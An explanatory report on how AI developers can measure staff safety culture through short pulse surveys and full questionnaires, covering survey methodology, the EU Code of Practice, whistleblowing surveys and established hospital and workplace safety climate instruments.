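# Measuring safety culture at AI developers: short pulse surveys and full questionnaires

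## What is safety culture, and what can a staff survey measure of it?

Safety culture is the set of shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger. The idea began in nuclear power and has since spread to airlines, hospitals, railways and offshore oil companies. It now matters for AI developers, the companies that build and release large AI models, because regulators and other outsiders want to know whether their staff take safety seriously and can speak up when something looks wrong. Staff surveys are an obvious way to find out, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists their results among its signs of a healthy risk culture. A company can ask its staff a few questions every month or so, or give them a long questionnaire every year or two. How much to trust either kind of survey depends first on what a questionnaire can measure.

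### Where the terms come from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. For some years the term had no settled meaning, and there was no guidance on how to assess safety culture. In *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear plant safety issues come first and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group expected every reader to say they already did all this, so it added an appendix of questions for self-examination. It also conceded that attitudes are intangible, so an assessor can only infer them from their outward signs.

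The IAEA later widened the definition. Its 2016 wording, which the radiation-protection glossary ICRPaedia reproduces in *Safety culture* (2019), covers protection and safety in general and no longer mentions nuclear plants. In *What is safety culture?*, the British rail safety body RSSB lists several definitions, including "the way we do things around here" and "a safety ethic", and says there is no universal one.

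The term "safety climate" is older than "safety culture" and comes from research in factories. In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar gave a 40-item questionnaire to workers at 20 Israeli companies. Judge, Mosher and Simpson, in *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, credit him with first formally defining safety climate as a summary of the overall perceptions that employees share about their work environment. In his survey, employees of the same company largely agreed, and companies with higher scores had safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective.

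Safety climate is how much priority staff believe safety actually gets at a given time. For example, an AI company may have a written policy that any researcher can halt a launch. The safety climate is reflected in whether researchers believe that a colleague who tried to do so would be thanked or get into trouble.

### Why a questionnaire reaches climate and not culture

The usual argument starts from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who described culture as three layers: artefacts, such as documents and visible behaviour, on the outside; espoused values, which people claim to hold, beneath them; and basic assumptions at the core. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, points out that basic assumptions are hidden even from the people who hold them, because everyone around them holds them too, and that they show only by comparison with another culture.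 Asking people about them directly is therefore no use. He has the same doubt about policy documents and about questionnaire answers, which he treats as statements of attitude. For instance, an AI company might operate on the assumption that a competitor will release the same capability within weeks whatever it does. Staff who have never worked anywhere else may not recognise this as an assumption, and so would not report it as one.

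Safety climate is easier to assess than safety culture. *Safety Climate in Organizations* (Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016) describes climate as more open to conscious evaluation, a surface from which one can infer something about the culture underneath. *Assessing safety climate in acute hospital settings* (Alsalem, Bowie and Morrison, 2018) repeats an earlier comparison of culture to an organisation's personality and climate to its mood. *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (Iwaya, Babar and Rashid, 2022), a study of software companies, notes that climate researchers work almost entirely with employee surveys, whereas the early culture researchers spent long periods inside the organisations they studied.

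Vu and De Cieri (2015), in *A review and evaluation of safety culture and safety climate measurement tools*, examined 220 publicly available questionnaires. Of these, 54 were labelled "safety culture", but most of the 54 measured safety climate. A company that announces the results of its "safety culture survey" has most likely measured its climate.

Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, used both questionnaires and interviews at the Norwegian rail administration. The two gave different pictures, and he concluded that questionnaires alone are insufficient for assessing culture. This is a single case from a railway, but the reason for the difference, that people cannot report what they do not notice, should also apply at an AI developer. Interviews and observation are not fully reliable either. Guldenmund admits that the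 layered model can accommodate almost any finding, because the outer layers may or may not match the core, and he leaves open whether a second researcher would infer the same assumptions.

Climate consists of perceptions of the workplace, so survey statements should describe the workplace. "We have delayed launches because of safety findings" does this, whereas "I worry about the risks of AI" records a personal attitude. Griffin and Curcuruto cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke in which questionnaires about perceptions tended to predict accidents better than those that mixed perceptions with attitudes. The distinction is also useful at AI developers because staff who disagree about how dangerous the technology is can still agree on whether the company delayed a launch.

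Climate is also shared by a group, so one person's impression does not amount to a climate, and a company-wide average may not describe any actual team. *A short scale for measuring safety climate* (Hahn and Murphy, 2008) reports that in one hospital, nurses averaged 18.95 and physicians 17.43 on a scale from 6 to 24. A research group and a product group at an AI company could differ in the same way.

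### What "safety" means at an AI developer

In a factory, safety mostly means that workers go home uninjured. In a hospital, it can mean the safety of workers or of patients, and Vu and De Cieri reviewed only questionnaires about workers' safety. An AI developer is more like a hospital or a nuclear plant than a factory. Its staff work in offices and face little physical risk, and the danger is mainly that its models may harm outsiders, through misuse or through their own behaviour.

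Now take the item "Safety is a high priority for management here". An employee may read it as a question about any of these:

- model safety, for instance whether a model could help someone build a weapon or act against its operators' instructions
- security, meaning the protection of model files and internal systems against theft and intrusion
- product safety, such as how a chatbot treats children
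- workplace safety, down to fire exits and desk chairs

A company could do well on the last and badly on the first and still get a high score. Comparisons between teams also become less reliable. If security engineers think of intrusions and policy staff think of weapons, their scores may differ only because they interpreted the survey differently.

Researchers in other fields treat each subject as a separate climate. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes safety climate as one of many climates in a work setting, and Iwaya and colleagues list safety, information security and privacy climates separately. They also explain that good security does not ensure privacy, because a company can guard personal data perfectly and still collect far too much of it. Similarly, an AI developer can secure a model very well even though the model is dangerous to everyone who uses it legitimately.

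Some of the items in Hahn and Murphy's hospital survey named the hazard, for example occupational exposure to HIV, while others referred to safety in general. For workers at two nuclear weapons sites, they replaced the named hazard with general phrases about health and safety. A model with two underlying factors fitted the hospital data slightly better than a model with one, but one factor was enough for the nuclear data. Hahn and Murphy suggest the mixed wording in the hospital survey as a possible reason. The effect was small, but it is a reason to avoid using "safety", "security" and "model risk" interchangeably in a questionnaire.

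It seems better for an AI developer's survey to name the hazard, with items about "serious harm from our models to people outside the company" or something equally plain. Vu and De Cieri report that in a questionnaire for truck drivers, items specific to the trade predicted outcomes better than generic ones did. However, evidence that a questionnaire works comes from the people who took it and the wording they saw, so it may not apply to new wording. Vu and De Cieri warn that a new population may also require new tests.

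A separate difficulty is that staff at an AI developer seldom see the people their models might hurt, whereas a nurse knows when a needle has pricked her. The worst outcomes the staff worry about are rare or still in the future. They therefore have to judge how high a priority safety is from what happens around them, such as who signs off a release or what happened to the last person who objected.

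### The terms for judging a survey

An *item* is one question or statement that a respondent rates, such as "My manager would back me if I asked to delay a release". A *dimension* is one aspect of climate that several items measure together. For example, openness to bad news could be measured by three items on whether AI staff report failed model tests, whether managers want to hear about them, and whether anybody follows up. Companies often publish a *favourable score*, the percentage of respondents who answer an item positively. If 70 of 100 engineers agree that their manager would back them, the score is 70%.

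*Reliability* is the degree to which a score is free of random error. An AI engineer who answers the same questions on Monday and again on Thursday should get nearly the same score if nothing at the company has changed. Most studies skip the second round and compute Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from how strongly the items of a scale correlate within a single round. Values near 1 are high, and Vu and De Cieri take 0.7 as the minimum. Alpha doesn't measure stability over time, which a company needs to know to interpret a change in score from one quarter to the next. None of the five hospital questionnaires that Alsalem and colleagues reviewed had a reported test of stability over time.

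*Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The board of an AI company might take a team's high score to mean that the team catches dangerous model behaviour before launch. The score is valid for that purpose only if high-scoring teams do catch more of it. To check validity, researchers test whether a score agrees with other measures of the same thing, correlates only weakly with unrelated things, and is linked to outcomes such as accidents. A scale can be highly reliable but invalid, for example when all its items measure how much staff like the chief executive.

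The *response rate* is the share of people invited to take a survey who answer it. If an AI company invites 1,000 employees and 600 reply, the response rate is 60%. *Nonresponse bias* is the error that results when people who don't reply differ from those who do. For example, if safety researchers who have lost faith in management delete the invitation while their colleagues reply, the company's average score will be too high.

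A good overall response rate can hide large differences within a company. *Methodological issues and pitfalls of short safety culture questionnaires* (Jagtman, Koornneef and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of an international aviation company in which 68% of employees responded, but the rate ranged from 37% in one country to 78% in another. More than half of all responses came from a single country, so its employees' views dominate the total. This doesn't prove that the results were biased, since the employees who didn't respond may have thought like those who did.

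### Three choices behind "pulse or full"

A *pulse survey* is a questionnaire of about one to ten questions, repeated several times a year or more. A *full questionnaire*, or full instrument, is a validated set of several dozen questions covering several dimensions, usually run every year or two. Each term combines three largely independent choices: how many questions to ask, how often to ask them, and whether to test them first.

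A survey can be short without being improvised. A *short form* is a reduced version of a full questionnaire, with questions chosen and tested by a stated method. Hahn and Murphy started with 16 items on four dimensions and kept the six with the strongest statistical link to their dimension. Three covered management commitment, which they considered the broadest dimension, and one covered each of the others. They then tested the six items on 1,450 hospital workers and 1,284 employees of the nuclear sites. The aviation survey was longer, with 25 safety culture statements, but Jagtman and colleagues chose them because they believed them important for safety, and wrote that there were too few to reflect each dimension accurately. The survey may still have been good enough for their purpose, which was to find weak spots and prepare interviews.

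Long questionnaires are not necessarily good either. Vu and De Cieri rated 125 original questionnaires for how well their makers had developed and tested them, and found 18 satisfactory, 62 partly satisfactory and 45 unsatisfactory. The 18 satisfactory ones had between 4 and 110 items. One researcher did most of the rating. About half of the partly satisfactory questionnaires got that rating because of incomplete reporting, so a weak rating often reflects missing evidence rather than evidence of a bad questionnaire.

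The table sets Hahn and Murphy's short form beside two of the hospital questionnaires in the review by Alsalem and colleagues.

| Questionnaire | Items | Cronbach's alpha | Link to safety outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short form by Hahn and Murphy | 6 | 0.71 to 0.85 in six groups of hospital staff | Higher scores went with fewer self-reported exposures to body fluids |
| Safety Organizing Scale | 9 | At least 0.88 | Higher scores went with fewer reported medication errors and patient falls |
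| Patient Safety Climate in Healthcare Organizations | 38 | 0.50 to 0.89, depending on the dimension | None in the study that introduced it |

The comparison is a little unfair to the longest of them. Its 38 items cover nine dimensions, with about four items each, so it is in effect nine short scales, three of which had low alphas. The Safety Organizing Scale uses all nine of its items to measure one thing, which makes a high alpha easier to reach. Its makers tested it only on registered nurses.

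If climate is like a mood, the result of a single survey depends on when it is run. The aviation company had very serious incidents while its survey was running, and one round of answers cannot separate their effect from the usual level. An AI developer that surveyed its staff in the week of a security breach would have the same problem. Repeating the survey would help, and this does not require a short or untested questionnaire. A company could take forty tested items and ask its staff ten of them each quarter.

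## What are staff at AI developers asked today?

The EU's rules for advanced AI already mention a staff survey, though only as an example. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is a voluntary tool, drafted by independent experts, that companies can use to show they meet those obligations. It came out on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI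 and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

Measure 8.3 of that chapter commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives seven examples of signs that a company has one. Six describe what the company does: leaders explain its safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, incentives discourage recklessness, reporting channels are in use and lead to action, workers hear about the whistleblower policy every year, and nobody retaliates against those who inform the authorities. The fourth example describes what staff think. A company meets it when "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so, and understand the safety framework, which sets out how the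 company manages those risks.

### Three items would be enough

A company could cover all of this with three statements for staff to rate:

1. I am comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks from our models.
2. I know which channels I can use to raise such concerns.
3. I understand our Safety and Security Framework.

These statements follow the Code's wording as closely as possible, though the Code itself contains no such statements. Together they make a pulse survey that takes about a minute.

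Only the first concerns safety climate, and it is about a feeling rather than the workplace. An engineer who has never had a concern can easily agree with it, as can one who has another job offer and nothing to lose. "Managers here listen when someone raises a concern about a model" would be closer to the kind of item that tends to predict accidents better, according to the evidence Griffin and Curcuruto cite.

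The other two are about knowledge, and people are poor judges of what they know. An engineer who has misread the Framework will agree in good faith that she understands it. Testing her would be better. Under the Code, a Framework must define tiers of systemic risk and describe the protections each tier requires, so a survey could ask which tier the company's latest model has reached. It could also ask staff to name one channel for raising a concern, instead of asking whether they know any. Such questions take longer and may feel like an exam, but the company can mark the answers right or wrong.

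Averaging the three items into a single score would be a mistake, because the score could rise while staff remained just as reluctant to raise concerns. Suppose 55% of staff are comfortable raising concerns, 60% know the channels and 60% say they understand the Framework, for an average of 58%. If a training course then lifts the last two figures to 95% and leaves the first unchanged, the average rises to 82%.

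### What the Code leaves open

Measure 8.3 does not specify the survey's wording, pass mark, minimum response rate or frequency, or who should run it. Each of these gaps gives companies a lot of discretion. For example, if a developer invites 1,000 employees, 300 answer and 240 say they are comfortable, the favourable score is 80%, but only 24% of those invited have said they are comfortable. The company could report either figure as a survey finding that staff are comfortable, though it would presumably choose the 80%.

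It is also unclear whose answers count. The Measure's aim is that the people responsible for managing systemic risk take a balanced approach to it, but the survey example refers to "staff". Suppose the same developer has 50 people in risk roles and this time everybody answers. If 40% of those 50 are comfortable raising concerns, and 90% of the other 950 are, the overall score is 87.5%. That score would look excellent even though 30 of the 50 people most likely to come across a dangerous result were not comfortable raising concerns.

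The chapter is far stricter about tests of models than about staff surveys. When a signatory evaluates whether a model could help with a cyberattack, Samwald and colleagues expect "high scientific and technical rigour", which they define as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Their examples of ways to show internal validity include large enough samples and measures of statistical significance. They could have set a similar requirement for staff surveys, even if only that the company report how many people answered. Without one, a developer can write its own questions, choose whom to ask and interpret the answers itself.

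A signatory can also skip the survey, because the seven indicators are examples joined by "and/or" and it may rely on the other six. The wording even gives a company with something to hide a reason to skip it. Only a good result counts as an indicator, so a developer that surveys its staff and finds them afraid to speak has no more to show than one that never asked.

Leaving all this open has an advantage. Fixed wording would have committed every signatory to three untested items, whereas the present text allows a company to use a validated full questionnaire. Samwald and colleagues also ask readers to interpret each Measure in light of its purpose, and they define "appropriate" measures as those suitable and necessary to achieve that purpose. The AI Office, the EU body to which signatories report, could therefore object to a survey that hardly anyone answered. But a company cannot know in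 advance whether the Office would object to a response rate of 60% or 30%, or whether it would object at all.

The AI Office can probably see the results if it asks. Signatories must track the processes and measures in their risk mitigation so they can show the Office that they are following the chapter. The glossary counts governance steps as mitigation, including those under Commitment 8, which contains Measure 8.3. Companies have to publish only summaries of their Framework and of their reports on individual models, and only where necessary. The model summaries must cover the results of risk assessments and the safety and security protections in place, but these requirements don't oblige a company to publish what its staff said.

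### From an example to a promise

A developer can take ready-made wording from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer and put it in the public domain. METR drew mainly on the EU Code and on SB-53, a California transparency law for developers of the most advanced models. It does not recommend the framework as good practice, and warns that it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

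In the template, the survey is no longer optional, because the imaginary company promotes a healthy risk culture "by doing all of the following". The company also now commits to surveying staff "regularly", but doesn't specify an interval. The three subjects and the requirement of anonymity are unchanged.

Writing the survey into a Framework has consequences that Measure 8.3 alone does not. Under the Code, a signatory reviews its Framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, including whether it has kept to the Framework. A company that had promised regular surveys and run none would have to record that. In California, as METR notes, SB-53 also covers materially false or misleading statements a developer makes about complying with its own framework, so a developer that claimed to have met a survey commitment would need to be able to support the claim.

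However, the template keeps the least useful part of the EU wording. The imaginary company promises to survey staff and to find that they are comfortable, informed and familiar with the framework. A company can control whether it asks, but it can't honestly promise what staff will answer. If a good survey finds that 40% of its engineers would rather keep quiet, the company has broken its own framework, and the easiest way to avoid that is to ask softer questions.

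A developer would do better to promise only what it controls. For instance, it could promise to give all staff the same survey items every six months, publish the response rate and the favourable score for each item, and explain what it will do about any score below a threshold it chose in advance. A bad result would then call for action but would not break the promise.

The template also names four key systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Survey items could list these four instead of using the legal term "systemic risk", because many engineers won't know what it covers.

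The template gives staff other chances to answer. Independent outsiders report at least quarterly on a set of questions, including one about internal transparency and whistleblowing protections, and employees can comment anonymously on the report and flag errors. The company also reports every three months on the risks of using its own models internally, and METR lists surveys of researchers about how much the models speed up their work as suitable evidence. A developer that already surveys its researchers each quarter about productivity could add three or four items on safety with very little extra effort.

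### A survey that employers do not run

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that works for better protection of AI employees who raise concerns. It developed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta may take part, even though Meta has not signed the Code.

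The core part takes five minutes, and people who want to say more can continue with a ten-minute extension. The questions are about four subjects:

- awareness of the concerns that staff could raise
- barriers to speaking up
- how concerns are evaluated
- the channels for disclosing them

The second and fourth overlap with Measure 8.3. The third goes further than the EU's survey example, which covers whether people feel able to speak but not what happens afterwards. None of the four covers the company's own safety framework. AIWI gives the length in minutes, not items, so it's unclear whether the core is as short as a typical pulse survey. It also presents the survey as a single exercise, and one round can't show whether a company is improving.

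Because the survey is anonymous, someone who has never worked at an AI developer could fill it in. AIWI uses four checks against this. First, it uses "verified entry points", which presumably means handing out links through known contacts. It expects this way of recruiting people to give a first indication of who they are and where they work. Second, while people are answering, it monitors metadata (data about how someone completes the form) for inconsistent navigation. Third, the survey includes trivial questions that only someone inside these organisations should be able to answer. Fourth, AIWI later removes conflicting answers that suggest bad faith.

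These checks should catch pranksters and careless outsiders. They are weaker against former employees, who know the same trivia as current ones, and against determined people with a friend at the company. They can also exclude genuine responses, because a new recruit may fail the trivia and honest people often contradict themselves in questionnaires. Without a figure for how many responses each check removes, outside readers cannot judge how much the checks affected the results.

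The checks also appear to conflict with the privacy promises. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection" but says it monitors metadata on survey completion. Both statements can be true if the first means only that AIWI stores nothing pointing to a person or device, such as an IP address, and it still keeps timings and the order in which someone moved through the form. In that case it should say so. It also states that "no data is being recorded", which can't be literally true of a survey. Timings alone would rarely identify anyone, so the practical danger seems small. The wording is more likely to damage trust, since the employees with the most to lose will read the privacy section closely.

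Other precautions are more convincing. AIWI advises people to use their own device and a private network instead of the company's, stores contact details separately from answers, and makes every question optional, including the one about which company the person works for. But some of its advice for people who would like an interview is poor. It suggests that Gmail users create an alias by adding "+survey" to their username, which doesn't hide their identity because the alias still contains their username.

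Leaving out the employer's name protects respondents but makes the results less useful to a regulator. The AI Office, for example, could use them to learn about the six companies together, but not to find out whether channels at one of them are failing. AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies in any case, and gives the sensible reason that staff then can't help their employer by making it look better than it is. An ordinary response rate can't be calculated, because anyone can open the survey from a public web page and there is no complete list of people invited.

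Who runs the survey may affect who answers it. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes AIWI as lobbying technology companies to be more open about their whistleblowing policies. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), which AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wrote with two co-authors, attacks OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Staff who agree with Koch may be more willing to take part than those who think their employer is behaving well. If so, the results will make the employer look worse than it is. A survey run by the employer could have the opposite bias.

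### Questions for companies instead of staff

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, asks about some of the same subjects but sends its questionnaire to the companies rather than their staff. For the summer 2025 edition, it asked them in detail about their whistleblowing policies (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, chose not to answer this part, but xAI and OpenAI did. The table pairs some of their answers with a question on the same subject that one would have to ask staff.

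| Subject | xAI's answer | OpenAI's answer | A question for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the policy | A policy exists but is not public | The policy is public | Have you read it? |
| Starting an investigation | Needs approval from management | The whistleblowing function can start one by itself, even into senior management | Would a report about a senior manager lead to an investigation? |
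| Anonymous reports | The policy does not provide for them | The policy allows them, with technical protection of identity | Do you trust the channel to keep your name secret? |
| Deadlines for replies and results | None | None | Do colleagues who report something hear back? |

The company is the right source for the middle columns because it knows what its policy contains, and outsiders can check its answers where the policy is public. An average employee might well get these details wrong. But a company can have an excellent policy that its engineers have never opened, or a strongly encrypted channel that they all believe sends messages straight to their manager. Management may not know about these problems, and has little reason to disclose them if it does.

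Even company lawyers can have trouble with a question's wording. One question was about which forms of retaliation the policy explicitly prohibits. OpenAI ticked almost all of the options but, because of the word "explicitly", added a note that its policy forbids retaliation in general and that the law already treats dismissal, demotion and pay cuts as forms of it. An engineer with five minutes for a survey has no room to add such a note, so the people analysing the results would not know how she had read the question.

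These answers also go out of date quickly. xAI said in July 2025 that its policy did not provide for anonymous reports. SB-53, which became law later that year, requires large frontier developers to give employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. xAI may have changed its policy since, but a new policy would not show that staff trust it.

### Published figures

None of these documents contains results from a staff survey at an AI developer. The Code and METR's template describe surveys that a company might run, and the Future of Life Institute records what companies report about themselves. AIWI has announced plans to publish a report, but no results seem to be public as of late 2026. Developers may well be asking their staff about safety and keeping the answers private, as Measure 8.3 allows.

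Results from one survey of "AI workers", run by the marketing firm Movchan Agency, did reach the press in the autumn of 2026 (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). In it, 82% said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Nearly one in four thought their company overstated what its AI could do.

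The headline mentions only safety, but according to Mousicos, the question behind the 82% was about "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns. Someone who said nothing when a colleague exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy in a sales meeting would count towards the figure. The question also seems to have had no time limit, so people with long careers would be more likely to say yes, whatever their current employer is like.

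Who the respondents were matters even more. "AI workers" could mean researchers at the six companies that AIWI is surveying, or people who install chatbots on retailers' websites. A marketing agency also benefits from a number that journalists want to repeat. The figure could still be right, but it would be unwise to quote it as a fact about the companies that build the most advanced models.

The approach improves on Measure 8.3 in one way, by asking people what they did rather than how comfortable they feel. A developer could do the same with more precise wording: "In the past six months, have you held back a concern about serious harm from one of our models?" The answer options would need to include "I had no such concern". Suppose 100 engineers reply, of whom 70 had no concern, 15 raised one and 15 kept quiet. Those who kept quiet are 15% of the respondents but half of those who had a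 concern. Without that option, the 70 who had no concern would answer no, and the company could announce that 85% of its engineers had not held anything back.

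## What does a full questionnaire contain, and does it fit an AI developer?

A full questionnaire takes ten minutes or more and covers many more aspects of safety climate than the three statements in the EU's example. Two of the best known come from hospitals, and a third, from the Nordic countries, deals with accidents at work. An AI developer that wants to use one has to work out which parts apply to an office where the danger comes from the product.

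### Three established questionnaires

The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) was adapted from a questionnaire for airline flight crews, which researchers wrote after finding that most airline accidents came from failures of teamwork, such as crew members not speaking up. The SAQ kept about a quarter of the flight crew questionnaire's items and added new ones for medical staff. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, 2006) reports answers from 10,843 people in 203 clinical areas, such as intensive care units and outpatient clinics, in the US, the UK and New Zealand.

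The Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture comes from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). *Assessing Patient Safety Culture in Hospital Settings* (Azyabi, Karwowski and Davahli, 2021) reviewed 66 hospital studies, of which 54 used this survey and only five used the SAQ. In 2019, AHRQ shortened the Hospital Survey from 42 items to 32 plus two single questions. It also reworded complicated items and added the answer "Does not apply/Don't know", according to its *New SOPS Hospital Survey 2.0*.

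The NOSACQ-50 is about injuries to workers and is the most widely used of the three. NFA's *The Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire* (2026), a poster from the Danish research centre that maintains it, reports more than 950 studies and 140,000 respondents across all sectors. The questionnaire is free and has over 50 language versions.

| | SAQ | Hospital Survey | NOSACQ-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
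| Items | 60, of which 30 form the dimensions | 42 in 2004; 32 plus two single items in 2019 | 50 |
| Dimensions | 6: teamwork, safety climate (in a narrower sense), perceptions of management, job satisfaction, working conditions, stress recognition | 12 in 2004, including management support, openness, response to error, event reporting, handoffs, staffing and teamwork; 10 in 2019 | 7: three on management (priority, empowerment, justice) and four on the workgroup (commitment, risk acceptance, communication and learning, trust in safety systems) |
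| Sample item | "In this ICU, it is difficult to discuss mistakes" | How often do staff report a mistake they corrected before it reached the patient? (paraphrased) | "We who work here break safety rules in order to complete work on time" |
| Answers | Five points, from strong disagreement to strong agreement | Five points, plus "Does not apply/Don't know" since 2019 | Four points, with no neutral answer |
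| Usual score | Percentage of positive answers, or a mean | Percentage of positive answers | Mean from 1 to 4 for each dimension |
| Time | 10 to 15 minutes | 10 to 15 minutes, for a form with extra items on diagnosis | Roughly 8 to 13 minutes at the SAQ's pace |

The form with extra items is AHRQ's *Hospital Survey on Patient Safety (Version 2.0)*. The last figure in the table is an estimate from the number of items.

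The two ways of scoring can give different impressions of the same team. Suppose seven of ten engineers agree slightly that their manager puts safety first. The favourable score is 70% whether the other three are neutral or strongly disagree. On a scale from 1 to 5, however, the mean is 3.7 if those three are neutral and 3.1 if they strongly disagree. A company that publishes only percentages can miss a small group of people who strongly disagree.

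Negatively worded items also need reverse scoring before anyone computes a mean. *Safety Climate and Occupational Injuries in the Iron and Steel Industries* gives the number of these items in each dimension of the NOSACQ-50, and they add up to 21 of the 50. Someone who strongly agrees that colleagues break safety rules to finish on time gives a 4, which becomes a 1. *Perceived health, musculoskeletal disorders, work conditions and safety climate* treats a mean above 3.30 as a good level. However, NFA's *Interpreting the Nordic Occupational Safety Climate Questionnaire NOSACQ-50 results* tells users to treat the results as a basis for discussion and not as a "grade book".

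In Sexton and colleagues' study, about one in five respondents found it difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care. In some clinical areas none of the staff found it difficult, and in others half did. An AI developer would want to break down its results by team in the same way, provided the teams were large enough to protect people's identities.

### How researchers build one

*Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)* (Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues, 2011) bases its dimensions on theory and earlier studies. Kines and colleagues reasoned that employees learn what the company will reward from how managers behave, so they included a dimension on management's priorities. Newcomers also pick up norms from their coworkers, so they gave the workgroup separate dimensions. Another dimension covers justice, because blame makes people hide errors, but letting someone who knowingly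 acted unsafely go unpunished also seems unfair. They left out how risky people think their work is because the answer depends heavily on personality.

Researchers then write more items than they need. Sexton and colleagues began with over 100 new items in addition to those from aviation. Pilot tests left 40 items in six dimensions, and a later analysis kept only 30 of these in the dimensions. Another 20 items stayed in the questionnaire because hospital managers found them interesting and useful, so half of the SAQ's 60 items don't belong to any dimension.

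*Measuring AI Leadership*, a preprint by Akben and Coyne (2026), describes a more recent questionnaire, which is not about AI developers but about how leaders guide people whose work involves AI. Akben and Coyne defined 36 narrow kinds of behaviour, wrote five items for each, and kept the best three, cutting the total from 180 items to 108.

Next, experts check whether each item fits its definition. Martins, Bucher Andary and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Psychometric Evaluation of a Patient Safety Culture Instrument*, adapted a nursing-home questionnaire for home care in French-speaking Switzerland. Nine experts rated each item's relevance from 1 to 4, and an item passed if at least 78% of them gave it a 3 or a 4. Of the seven items that failed, the team revised six and dropped one. Akben and Coyne used a harder test, in which raters with doctorates compared each item with its own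 definition and with those of similar concepts. Of the 180 items, 174 clearly fitted their own definition best. This comparison guards against, for example, an item meant to measure openness to bad news that actually measures whether people like their boss.

Ordinary staff may misread a question that experts understand, so a few people from the target group answer the questionnaire while thinking aloud. Martins and colleagues did this with eight home care workers, for about an hour each, and made small changes to the wording. At an AI developer, such interviews would quickly show whether staff associate "safety" with weapons, hacking or office ergonomics.

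A larger trial then shows which items are not useful. In the home-care survey, 90% of respondents agreed that staff treat each other with respect, so the item barely distinguished satisfied people from dissatisfied ones. Another item asked whether the organisation was doing more for client safety than a year earlier. A third said it did not apply or they did not know, and newcomers were especially likely to say so. That item would have the same problem at an AI developer where many people had joined within the past year.

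### Factor analysis and reliability

Researchers use factor analysis to check, from the correlations between answers, whether the items form the intended dimensions. Suppose an AI developer tries out three items on whether managers put safety before deadlines and three on whether staff report odd model behaviour. People who agree with one management item usually agree with the other two, and the same is true of the reporting items, but answers on management barely predict answers on reporting. Factor analysis will then find two groups of items. Each group suggests a factor, an unseen quantity that presumably influences the answers.

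Each item has a loading, which measures how strongly it is related to its factor. A loading of 0.8 is strong, and researchers often treat one below 0.4 as too weak. Researchers can also use loadings to predict how items should correlate. If two management items load only on the same factor, at 0.8 and 0.7, their correlation should be about 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. An observed correlation of 0.55 would support the grouping, while 0.2 would suggest a problem with it.

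In an exploratory factor analysis, researchers derive the groups from the data. In a confirmatory one, they state the groups in advance and compare the correlations those groups predict with the observed ones. They should use new respondents for this, because a grouping chosen to fit one set of answers will fit that set well. Akben and Coyne chose their items using 590 records from one set of leaders and tested them on 601 records from another. But Sexton and colleagues dropped ten items one at a time until the fit was satisfactory, and reported the fit for the same respondents. Their published figures may therefore overstate how well the SAQ's grouping fits.

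The SAQ's six dimensions describe differences between people in the same clinical area better than differences between clinical areas, which is a weakness because comparing clinical areas is one of the questionnaire's main uses. One measure of fit, the SRMR, is roughly the typical gap between predicted and real correlations. Sexton and colleagues wanted it to be no higher than 0.10, but it was 0.04 within clinical areas and 0.17 between them. Other measures, which combine both levels, met their targets.

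Martins and colleagues measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which was at least 0.70 for every dimension except compliance with procedures, where it was only 0.39. That dimension had two items, because the experts had rejected a third about staff taking shortcuts. They thought shortcuts were a way to cope with a heavy workload and did not always endanger clients. Martins and colleagues kept the two items because the experts thought compliance was important, but suggested analysing each one separately. This seems reasonable, but a company that did the same could no longer report a single score for compliance.

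The last step is a retest. The interval has to be long enough for people to forget their first answers and short enough that the climate hasn't changed. Two weeks might work at an AI developer, unless a launch or a security incident happens in between.

### How well the hospital questionnaires did

None of the five studies that Alsalem and colleagues reviewed reported a retest. *Measuring safety climate in acute hospitals* (Soh, Barker and colleagues, 2016) partly fills this gap for the SAQ by citing earlier studies that found good retest reliability.

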